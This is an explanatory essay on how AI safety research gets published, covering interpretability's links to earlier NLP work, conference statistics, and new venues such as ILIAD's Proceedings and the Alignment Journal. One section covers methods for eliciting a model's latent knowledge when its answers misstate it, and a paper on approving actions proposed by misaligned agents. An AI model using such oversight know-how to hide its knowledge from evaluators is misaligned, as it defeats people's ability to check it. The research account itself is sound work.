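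Others in the new community were even further from academic publishing. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, on LessWrong and the related AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops, including one at MIT. Some people in AI safety opposed publishing at all because they thought the findings could speed up dangerous capabilities. Researchers on the forums may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent because they weren't interested, when many NLP researchers did not know the community existed.

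MIRI had published in much the same way, with technical reports on its own website and discussion on LessWrong. Starting outside academia therefore cannot by itself explain why agent foundations remained outside it.

### Methods that academics already knew

Academics had been using methods similar to those of mechanistic interpretability for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace many of the community's tools to earlier NLP research, and the table gives four examples.

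| Method | Academic precedent | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | Probes, applied to language from about 2016 | It reads a prediction from a middle layer using the model's own output step, with no classifier to train |
| Circuit discovery in language models (from 2021) | Causal tests of single neurons and attention heads, 2019 to 2020 | It traces how several components work together on one task |
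| Sparse autoencoders (2023) | Sparse coding of word vectors, 2018 | It separates the mixed features in a language model's internal activations |
| Steering vectors (2022 to 2023) | Arithmetic with word vectors, 2013 | It changes what a model writes, by adding a vector to its activations |

A pseudonymous LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens. A language model normally converts its activations into scores for the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies this conversion to an earlier layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The lens needs no training, so it can't learn the task by itself, as a probe can. But neither method shows whether later layers use the information it finds.

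Vig and colleagues had measured the effect of individual neurons and attention heads in 2020, and other NLP researchers had described heads with predictable behaviour. The explanation of induction heads was new mainly because it required two heads in different layers. Circuit researchers generally look for a group of components that together reproduce most of the model's performance on a narrow task. This differed from earlier NLP work partly in degree, since Geiger and colleagues had already tested whether BERT followed a whole procedure.

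A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning, even where the model's neurons have several. NLP researchers had used the same idea to make word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, easier to interpret. Word vectors are also the precedent for steering. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Steering applies similar arithmetic to a model while it runs. The boundary between the communities is unclear here, since an early paper on steering vectors appeared at ACL in 2022.

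### The first conference papers

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the first conference papers to describe their work as mechanistic appeared at ICLR 2023. One explained how a small version of GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Another studied a small network that learns arithmetic. The network first memorises its training examples and begins to solve new ones only much later.

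Public models helped make these papers legible. Anyone could download GPT-2, and the arithmetic network was small enough for other researchers to train. Anthropic kept its large models private, but others reproduced the main results about induction heads in their own models.

The experiments were also easy to check, and researchers could correct them. After publishing their framework, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in their software that affected one diagram. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the small model was a little more complicated than they had thought.

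It is less clear how much the newcomers gained from reviewers who already knew their methods. Machine learning conferences had accepted earlier work of this kind, including Vig and colleagues' study at NeurIPS in 2020, so some reviewers could recognise a probe or a patching experiment. But the reviewers who knew the methods best reviewed for NLP conferences, which the newcomers mostly avoided. Expert reviewers might also have been stricter, because they would have noticed missing citations.

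Neel Nanda, who led the arithmetic study, also had to adapt it to academic interests and language, which he wrote took "a bunch of effort". Some authors had help from insiders. Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, co-wrote both papers and a third at the same conference, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

### The charge of reinvention

As these papers spread, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were ignoring their work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called one 2023 paper important but said it failed to engage with about five years of research. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others wrote that particular findings were not new.

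The clearest case is activation patching, which Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field credited to a paper from that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead attribute it to Vig and colleagues and to Geiger and colleagues, both in 2020. They also observe that popular tutorials and guides often began their histories of the field in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could read a good deal without finding the earlier work.

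The charge fits some papers better than others. Elhage and colleagues discussed earlier studies of attention heads, directed readers to a review of research on BERT, and wrote that most of their mathematical observations were not new. The complaints are good evidence that academics could read mechanistic work, since people have to understand a result to recognize it as old. The 2016 reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" had also pointed out missed literature, but they struggled to see why MIRI wanted the result. NLP researchers could see why someone would want mechanistic results, because they were already trying to explain the same models.

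Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from NLP interpretability, partly defend the newcomers, crediting them with the subject's new popularity and with bringing energy and money to it. Charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars in grants. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people about to start PhDs which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly chose mechanistic interpretability.

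The newcomers also changed which questions received attention. They worked on polysemantic neurons and on how abilities form during training, although NLP researchers had already studied both. Anthropic's work could redirect much of the community at once, as its 2023 results on sparse autoencoders did.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Andreas suspected that mechanistic interpretability differed from other interpretability mainly in its authors' social networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", two based on methods and two based on people. The table applies them to two earlier studies from the NLP community.

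| Meaning | What counts | Vig and colleagues' tests of neurons in GPT-2 | Hewitt and Liang's probes of ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the community that grew out of AI safety | No | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research | Yes | Yes |

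Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal account from input to output, which would exclude induction heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that many NLP researchers adopted the label because it had attracted students, funders and wider discussion. A rise in the number of "mechanistic" papers may therefore partly reflect existing lines of work under a new name.

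The two communities met more often after 2023, though mostly on the newcomers' side. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel that year, and Belinkov publicly asked them to submit papers to NLP venues, but few did. Nanda conceded the point. One deterrent had been ACL's restrictions on preprints, which it has since dropped.

The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine learning conference took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024. ICML (2024) lists 93 accepted papers on the workshop's page. The seven organisers included academics from Oxford, Tel Aviv, Berkeley and MIT, as well as Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind. Reviewers did not know the authors' names, and judged papers of four or eight pages on their originality, technical strength and relevance. The workshop had no formal proceedings, and it welcomed software, tutorials and negative results, which are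 harder to publish at a main conference.

The organisers wrote that industry and academia still seemed to work in relatively separate threads, with slightly different notation and terms. Their call for papers cited Vig and colleagues on activation patching, and Saphra was on the panel. In the call, they also repeated the common criticism that the field relied on hand-picked toy tasks, and they asked for cases where its methods beat simpler ones in a "fair fight", the comparison with baselines that a machine learning reviewer would expect.

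### A part of ELK becomes a probe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed ELK, a problem in alignment theory, in a report they shared as an online document. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned part of the problem into an experiment in a conference paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The lead author, Collin Burns, had also worked with Gates on the pilot study of what conference authors like to read.

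"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" looks for what a model represents as true without using its answers or any human labels. Its method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the method gives the model two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and saves its activations for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text's activations, and likewise for "No", so that a probe trained on the activations cannot simply detect which word came last.

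A linear probe turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The second term is not enough by itself, since a probe could make it zero by labelling every text false. Burns and colleagues named the method contrast-consistent search (CCS).

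They tested CCS on ten datasets, with questions on subjects including the sentiment of reviews, the topics of texts and common sense. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The CCS tests still used human labels for one step. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", so the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

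Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions answered incorrectly. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result seems to show that the model had information its answers did not reflect. The drop may have been due to the prompt's unusual format rather than the incorrect answers, since the model behaved similarly when the opening questions were answered correctly.

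Burns and colleagues listed "AI alignment" as the first keyword of their paper, which ICLR accepted for 2023. The link to alignment evidently did not prevent the acceptance of a paper that also had a loss function, datasets and baselines. Burns explained the paper's wider purpose in a separate, mainly conceptual post for alignment researchers, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*.

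Critics could now test the idea too. A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting knowledge. Let h be 1 if a question has some yes-or-no property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. For a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has a perfect score, even if the property is irrelevant.

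The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and stated her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

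Other researchers tried to repair the method. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, an ICML 2023 workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used statements joined by "and" to work out which side of the probe means "true" without labels. It also improved the method's poor performance on autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies a weakness in the step that subtracts averages. This step removes the most prominent difference between the texts, "Yes" against "No", but the next most prominent difference may be something other than truth.

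The Alice experiment is close to the original ELK problem. In the vault example, people who see only the faked picture believe that the vault is full. Their beliefs are consistent, since they think "the vault is full" is true and its negation false. If a model represents what those people believe, a probe could find that representation and score perfectly, even though the model has detected the theft. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from the knowledge of someone it is simulating.

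Burns and colleagues had acknowledged that they wanted to make progress on existing models, whereas ELK asks for a method that works in the worst case. They did not test models that were actively lying, and they used datasets with known answers so that they could measure accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which Burns later wrote with Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes another approach. It performs about as well as training on human labels on tests of common misconceptions, grade-school mathematics and judgments of helpfulness, all of which people can still label.

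## Where each subfield publishes, 2024 to 2026

Safety papers were still rare at the main machine learning conferences when ICLR accepted the probing paper by Burns and colleagues for 2023. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 101 safety papers that year, or 1.5% of their papers, up from 0.3% in 2019. The share reached 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, when ICLR and ICML together accepted 999 safety papers.

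These figures come from a 2026 classification of 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, meaning work on advanced models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers in the safety class and assigned each of those to one of 17 subfields.

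| Subfield | Typical subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What a model computes and why | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to pursue intended goals | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections against misuse | 199 | 8.5% |
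| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people cannot easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities that could cause great harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watching deployed models for bad behaviour | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from several AI systems interacting | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 1.5% |
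| Agent foundations | What agency, reasoning and good decisions are | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limiting the harm from a model that works against its users | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to respond | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Models that researchers give a flaw in order to study it | 5 | 0.2% |
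| Biorisk | AI and biological weapons | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter | 2 | 0.1% |

Interpretability accounts for about 28% of the safety papers and agent foundations for about 1%. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Few reviewers are likely to have reviewed an agent foundations paper. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. At the average rate for all three conferences, two or three of the accepted papers would be about agent foundations. If agent foundations papers are accepted as often as others, that implies about ten submissions. With three reviews each, they would have reached about 30 of the 21,921 reviewers.

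### What the count leaves out

A few misread abstracts could change the smaller figures a lot. But even if the language model missed half of the agent foundations papers, the true total would be 54, and interpretability would still have 12 times as many.

Other errors probably make the counts too low. Explainability was a separate class, so the 657 interpretability papers will exclude most studies of saliency maps. They also exclude everything from ACL and EMNLP, where NLP researchers publish much of their interpretability work. The count may also miss some agent foundations papers. The model was unlikely to class a paper on cooperating programs as safety if its abstract mentioned only game theory. The count also excludes UAI, TARK and the philosophy journals, where MIRI's researchers had published.

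Like MIRI's list of its own publications, the count does not record submissions or rejections.

A subfield can have many people working in it and still be nearly absent from the proceedings. The count includes only five papers on model organisms, but AI companies and safety groups often describe such models in preprints and on their own websites. The figure is also low because each paper gets only one label, and a study of a deliberately deceptive model could just as well go under scheming and deception. Control, with nine papers, is another active subfield with one of the lowest counts.

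Another collection, *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, gives a rough idea of how much work appears outside the three conferences. By April 2026, its database held nearly 4,000 safety papers, while the conferences had accepted about 2,300 since 2020, including those from ICML 2026. The project began with about 350 papers and collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then read those it confidently classed as safety. The two projects define safety differently, so the difference between their totals does not measure how much work appears outside the conferences. The larger collection was also incomplete, with nothing from Distill, where Olah and colleagues had published their work on circuits.

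Some main-conference papers are missing from the count too. AAAI (2025) published 586 pages from an alignment track at its 2025 conference, probably several dozen papers. For the 2026 track, AAAI asked reviewers to judge whether a paper addresses a problem central to safe and aligned AI and engages with earlier alignment research. A paper on trusting a smarter successor might do better under these criteria than at ICML, where reviewers may not know why anyone wants the result. But reviewers also had to judge whether the evaluation proved the method useful, and the track's keywords included interpretability and superintelligence but not agent foundations.

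### Workshops and meetings

The mechanistic interpretability workshop first met at ICML 2024 and then moved to NeurIPS 2025, where it drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The whole conference had about 29,000 attendees, according to *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (BorisTheBrave, 2025). BorisTheBrave presented a poster at the workshop without ever having attended an academic conference in person before.

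Workshop organizers must compete for a place each year. Neu and Paquette, in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, describe choosing 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 proposals the year before. They first cut the list to about 70 by removing proposals with weak plans or no clear relevance to ICML's audience. Then they compared proposals on similar subjects, relying partly on their own taste. They sometimes chose a new group over one that wanted to repeat an earlier workshop.

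The third mechanistic interpretability workshop was accepted. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno had proposed a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. Pragmatic researchers want enough understanding to be useful, while ambitious ones hope to explain much more of what a network does. The organisers could assume that the audience wanted to understand networks and invite them to debate how to do it.

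ICML's list of workshops does not mention agent foundations. A few workshops covered neighbouring subjects, including "New Frontiers in Game-Theoretic Learning" and "Philosophy Meets Machine Learning: What Counts as Trustworthy?". Neu and Paquette do not list the rejected proposals, so it is unclear whether anyone proposed a workshop on agent foundations.

Agent foundations researchers had their own meetings. ILIAD, an organisation that supports mathematical research on alignment, planned Agent Foundations 2026 for about 35 people over five days in March at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It was the third conference in a series. ILIAD planned for 150 to 200 people at its larger annual conference in Berkeley in August, where tickets were free and participants could propose and lead their own sessions. The Berkeley conference covered agent foundations along with scalable oversight,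 the mathematics of how networks learn, and safety through debate between AI systems.

The interpretability workshop at NeurIPS was about 17 times as large as Agent Foundations 2026, and interpretability had 24 times as many conference papers. The similar ratios are weak evidence that much of the gap in papers comes from a difference in the number of researchers. Many people at the workshop probably came only to listen, while ILIAD selected its participants from applicants and limited the places. An open workshop on agent foundations at NeurIPS might attract far more than 35 people.

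### Nine papers in eight months

ILIAD also tried to give theorists somewhere to publish, through its *Proceedings*. In a progress report on the project, ILIAD wrote that some academics considered alignment work sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers considered academic work slow, incremental and too concerned with credentials. ILIAD found a good deal of truth in both complaints. Many conceptual and mathematical papers still had no good academic venue, so authors posted them on the Alignment Forum or discussed them privately.

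About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference, in August and September 2024. The first issue of the *Proceedings* contained nine workshop papers and came out more than eight months after the conference. ILIAD called the delay "silly" and wanted to cut it to at most two months. On its first attempt, the theorists' own venue took longer to publish papers than a machine learning conference would have taken to decide on them.

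The organisers received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and the quality was good overall. Reviewing was harder. The organisers struggled to apply a consistent standard and had other work that took priority. Each author had to write two reviews of randomly assigned papers, often outside their expertise. Agent foundations papers can therefore get poorly matched reviewers even at a meeting of alignment theorists. "Mathematical alignment research" covers several specialisms, and someone who studies how networks learn may know little about Löb's theorem.

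ILIAD planned to pay reviewers for the second issue, which was attached to the August 2025 conference. It offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 to the reviewer who wrote an accepted paper's "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's contribution, its weaknesses and the readers it would suit. Provisional acceptance would also come with an invitation to give a featured talk.

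The Alignment Journal, which grew out of this project, later estimated the cost at about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors after the conference. The organisers had expected arguments over the reviewer abstracts, but there were very few. As of April 2026, the organisers had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the scheme, so it was too early to say how much the money had helped.

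### The Alignment Journal

The founders of the Alignment Journal first announced it in early 2026. They wanted to publish work that needs stricter review than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference, for example because it does not improve a benchmark score. They based this plan on the common complaint that conferences serve foundational research badly. However, they gave no figures on rejected papers, and NeurIPS does not require experiments in theory papers. A shortage of suitable reviewers is a better reason for a new venue, because conferences cannot fix it by changing their rules.

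The journal's editors can invite anyone to review, including logicians and economists who have never written for a machine learning conference. Anyone can also volunteer to review a particular paper, but an editor decides whether they have the expertise. The journal takes submissions all year.

The journal pays reviewers more than the *Proceedings* did. One proposed scale started at $100 plus $20 a page, doubled that for an excellent review, and added $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the abstract. The organisers acknowledged that payment might look odd to other academics and cause disputes over the quality of reviews. Some government researchers and foreign students cannot accept the money.

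The Alignment Journal announced its boards in September 2026. The senior editors, who decide what to publish, include Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI, and machine learning academics at MIT, Stanford and University College London. The advisers include Paul Christiano; Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI; and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026. The editors could probably find qualified reviewers for papers like MIRI's more easily than Open Philanthropy did in 2016.

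The editors want papers whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Such a paper could contribute a theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong. The subjects they especially welcome include decision theory and agent foundations. Each accepted paper must be correct and add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at the time. The editors also welcome impossibility theorems, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason.

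They are much less interested in ordinary interpretability. They decline to review papers that report what researchers found in a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish". Under this rule, they would probably have turned away the account of curve detectors in InceptionV1. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues that a probe can score perfectly without detecting knowledge would have a better chance, because it concerns what a whole method can establish. They also decline benchmark papers and most evaluations of models' abilities.

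An interpretability researcher therefore faces roughly the reverse of a theorist's problem at ICML. A careful experiment on one model, with good baselines, suits a conference, but the journal may reject it before review. This is less serious for the interpretability researcher, who can publish elsewhere. ILIAD gave the availability of other venues as a reason to avoid "almost all interpretability" in its *Proceedings*. The journal does accept rigorous experiments on misalignment in leading AI systems and experiments that test a theoretical claim.

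It is also archival, so authors cannot publish the same paper elsewhere. They can submit an expanded version of a conference paper if it adds substantial new results or analysis, but restoring omitted proofs is not enough. This could be a problem for theorists, who sometimes publish a short version first. For example, a version of the TARK paper on logical induction that only restored its proofs would not qualify.

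The journal's scope was uncertain at first. One reader argued in the discussion of *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* that most of the important questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy. The organisers called this a big question and asked for examples of good papers. Their later list of subjects includes moral philosophy, but a speculative essay would still have to be precise enough that a reviewer could show it to be wrong. Another reader thought the announcement assumed the worldview of LessWrong and might put off other academics. An organiser replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording.

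The Alignment Journal opened to all authors on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, *The Alignment Journal*, 2026). That day, its homepage listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers and had three, but this is weak evidence of how hard it will be to find the rest, because open submissions had only just begun.

One of the four, "Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents", is about AI agents that need approval before they act. Suppose a person cares equally about cost and quality, while one AI reviewer cares only about cost and another only about quality, so neither fully shares the person's goals. Each approves a proposal only if, by its own measure, the proposal is at least as good as a default plan. If both approve, the proposal is no worse than the default in either respect, so the person can safely accept it. To accept proposals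 despite one disapproval, the person could use two reviewers of each kind, since any three of the four include at least one of each kind.

The paper proves a general condition. A rule that tolerates k disapprovals is safe exactly when, after the removal of any k reviewers, the person's utility U can be written as

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + r,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the remaining reviewers' utilities, measured relative to the default. The multipliers a₁, a₂ and so on are never negative, and neither is r for any proposal the agent could make. If all the remaining reviewers approve, every term on the right is zero or more, so U is too.

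The theorem does not depend on any particular model, as the journal requires. But the paper also uses a standard reinforcement learning framework and includes experiments in which existing models act as reviewers. A conference reviewer could probably follow it, so the journal will compete with conferences for some papers and also accept papers that do not suit conferences.

### Whether conference acceptance helps safety

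Most of the growth in safety papers at the three conferences comes from people outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The 2026 classification searched the papers for a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and used a language model to check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a group on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be retrieved did (about 16%). The classification estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, which would raise the 2026 figure by only a percentage point or two. Connections to groups missing from the list would not be counted.

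Safety organisations still publish many papers. Of the papers found in the search, 48 are credited mainly to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, and 42 to Google DeepMind, though 107 have at least one Google DeepMind author. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, and no other philanthropic funder is acknowledged in more than ten. But if all these organisations had stopped publishing in 2026, the conferences would still have accepted several hundred safety papers.

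Outsiders bring skills, students and computing resources that safety funders do not have to pay for, which is good news for anyone who thinks the field needs more researchers. In *You Should Go to ML Conferences* (2024), Jan Kulveit encouraged alignment researchers to follow machine learning conferences. By his count, about a third of the papers that had won best-paper awards at ICML were relevant to safety or alignment. He guessed that a conference had two or three times as much safety-relevant work on current methods as a reader would find through LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar channels. At a poster, a visitor can ask the authors about a doubtful assumption and often get an answer in under a minute.

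Kulveit also made the NLP researchers' charge of reinvention against machine learning academics. He thought they were one to five years behind the alignment forums on conceptual questions and rarely cited the forums' earlier discussions, usually because they did not know about them. He found this useful because when people who have never read the forums reach the same idea, that is some evidence that the idea is not just a habit of one community. He wanted alignment researchers to turn more of their posts into conference papers, especially posts on the limits of safety methods that others are likely to try. Kulveit has since become a senior editor of the Alignment Journal.

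Some of his readers were less enthusiastic. One wrote that a huge fraction of conference papers would not replicate, used overly simple settings, or never became useful, and that academic work on language models was behind AI companies' internal work. This reader went to conferences mainly to meet people. Another thought that following the right researchers online gave most of the same benefits months earlier. BorisTheBrave enjoyed NeurIPS 2025 but found most of the research there about half a year out of date because of publication delays.

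*I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* makes a more basic complaint. It concludes that most of the papers in its database are not substantive, because academics write papers to earn citations and good jobs rather than to prevent a catastrophe. Language models are so complicated that researchers can always find new questions they enjoy studying. Interpretability seems especially open to this problem, since almost any trained network offers something to explain. Agent foundations researchers can also choose problems for their elegance, but they have had less chance of getting a conference paper that way.

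Organisers have tried to make authors think about relevance. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered $50,000 in prizes for papers that explained well how their research related to existential risk, and another $50,000 for the best papers. AAAI's later alignment track made relevance a review criterion. That criterion probably influences which projects people choose more than the prizes did, because an author can compete for a prize by adding a few paragraphs to a finished paper.

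It is unclear how many of the new papers would help with dangerous systems. The classification does not score papers for relevance to existential risk, because language models did this poorly and human judgments were sometimes contradictory. But it also recommends more effort on the relevance and quality of existing researchers' work, not only on increasing the number of papers and researchers. The complaint that most safety papers are academic exercises comes from one person who had spent about a month in the field and read the papers largely through Claude's summaries. That person still found the papers useful as a source of datasets for a separate project on removing political bias from a Chinese language model.

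## What a newcomer has had to know, 2014 to 2026

Someone a month into the field can survey thousands of safety papers with an AI model's help. Contributing to a subfield takes more preparation, and both interpretability and agent foundations have guides to what newcomers should learn. The oldest, MIRI's, dates from 2014.

### MIRI's reading list

In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares describes the work as much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning. He recommends 18 textbook chapters on set theory, four on computability and logic, and five on probability. Most modern mathematics is built on set theory, including the papers he lists. Computability theory establishes what no computer program can do, and probability matters because every topic on MIRI's agenda involves reasoning under uncertainty. Readers should also know John von Neumann and Oskar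 Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score.

Machine learning mattered less. The first version of the guide didn't include an AI textbook, and when some readers complained, Soares replied that people could understand and contribute to MIRI's research without knowing modern AI techniques. He later added a textbook anyway, and the guide now also recommends an online machine learning course.

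After the basics, newcomers choose one topic and study it in depth.

| Topic | What to study after the basics |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Solomonoff's idealised predictor, AIXI, and papers on agents inside their environment |
| Decision theory | Textbooks on decision theory and game theory, then provability logic |
| Logical uncertainty | More probability, then papers from Gaifman's onwards |
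| Vingean reflection | First-order logic, then papers on systems that reason about themselves |
| Corrigibility, or getting a system to accept correction | One or two papers |
| Value learning | Papers on how a system could learn what people want |

Corrigibility required so little reading because the topic was very new. Linear algebra, the most important mathematics for interpretability, appears only in a list of optional tools, next to topology and category theory. Much of the required material is undergraduate-level mathematics or philosophy, and the proof that two FairBots cooperate is typical of the logic involved.

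The harder step came after the reading, when Soares told newcomers to look through an online research forum for an open problem and solve it. He admitted that posts there could be "quite opaque", because the forum was for researchers who already shared the same background. He also wrote that most of the extra technical reports on Vingean reflection did not explain their motivations well. The other way into MIRI was to attend a workshop, but places were limited and workshops were often far apart.

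In 2019, MIRI added Scott Garrabrant's "Fixed Point Exercises". Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, had found introductory classes in every branch of mathematics helpful, and later classes much less so. He advised people to learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, 0.5 is a fixed point of f(x) = 1 − x. Fixed point theorems guarantee that the balancing prices in logical induction exist, and they supply the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem.

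By June 2022, MIRI was hiring less and had stopped running its workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. Its research guide had changed little since 2015. A later alternative, the Moonshot Alignment Program's *Agent Foundations Theory research guide*, covers five problems and also draws on philosophy of mind and computational neuroscience. It calls the field "highly fragmented across different researchers", so newcomers have to piece the work together before they can add to it.

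### A month of interpretability basics

Nanda wrote in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need. The guide lists linear algebra first, including change of basis. For example, if two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, a researcher can describe the same state by their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. If the sum depends only on whether the text is in French, while each neuron also responds to other things, the new description makes the French feature easy to see.

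Nanda's *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2022) gives success criteria for each step, so readers can skip what they can already do. Much of it comments on Callum McDougall's tutorials, which include exercises and solutions.

McDougall also wrote tutorials for ARENA, a training course for AI safety research. ARENA looks for applicants who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Its eighth round lasted five weeks, from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Anyone can work through the material online for free. As of August 2026, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), the curriculum had six sets of exercises on fundamentals, including PyTorch, a software library for building and training networks. The largest chapter, on transformers and interpretability, had twelve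 sets and included building a transformer from scratch.

Nanda now advises newcomers who already know some Python and machine learning to spend at most a month on the basics. In that month they should write a small transformer in PyTorch, learn to use activation patching, linear probes and sparse autoencoders, and look at the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network. He suggests basic probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus, but generally tells people not to bother with other mathematics.

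Newcomers spend the next two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, such as repeating a published result on a newer model. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and continue only the projects that go well. Someone who follows this plan does their first research after about a month and starts more ambitious projects after about two. MIRI's guide has no stage like this between the textbooks and the open problems.

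Interpretability guides go out of date quickly. Nanda no longer recommends studying small networks that learn arithmetic, the subject of one of the first mechanistic papers at ICLR. Finding a circuit used to be a result in itself, but Nanda now thinks researchers should use the circuit to learn something less obvious about the model. A newcomer can therefore learn the right skills from the famous papers and still choose an outdated project.

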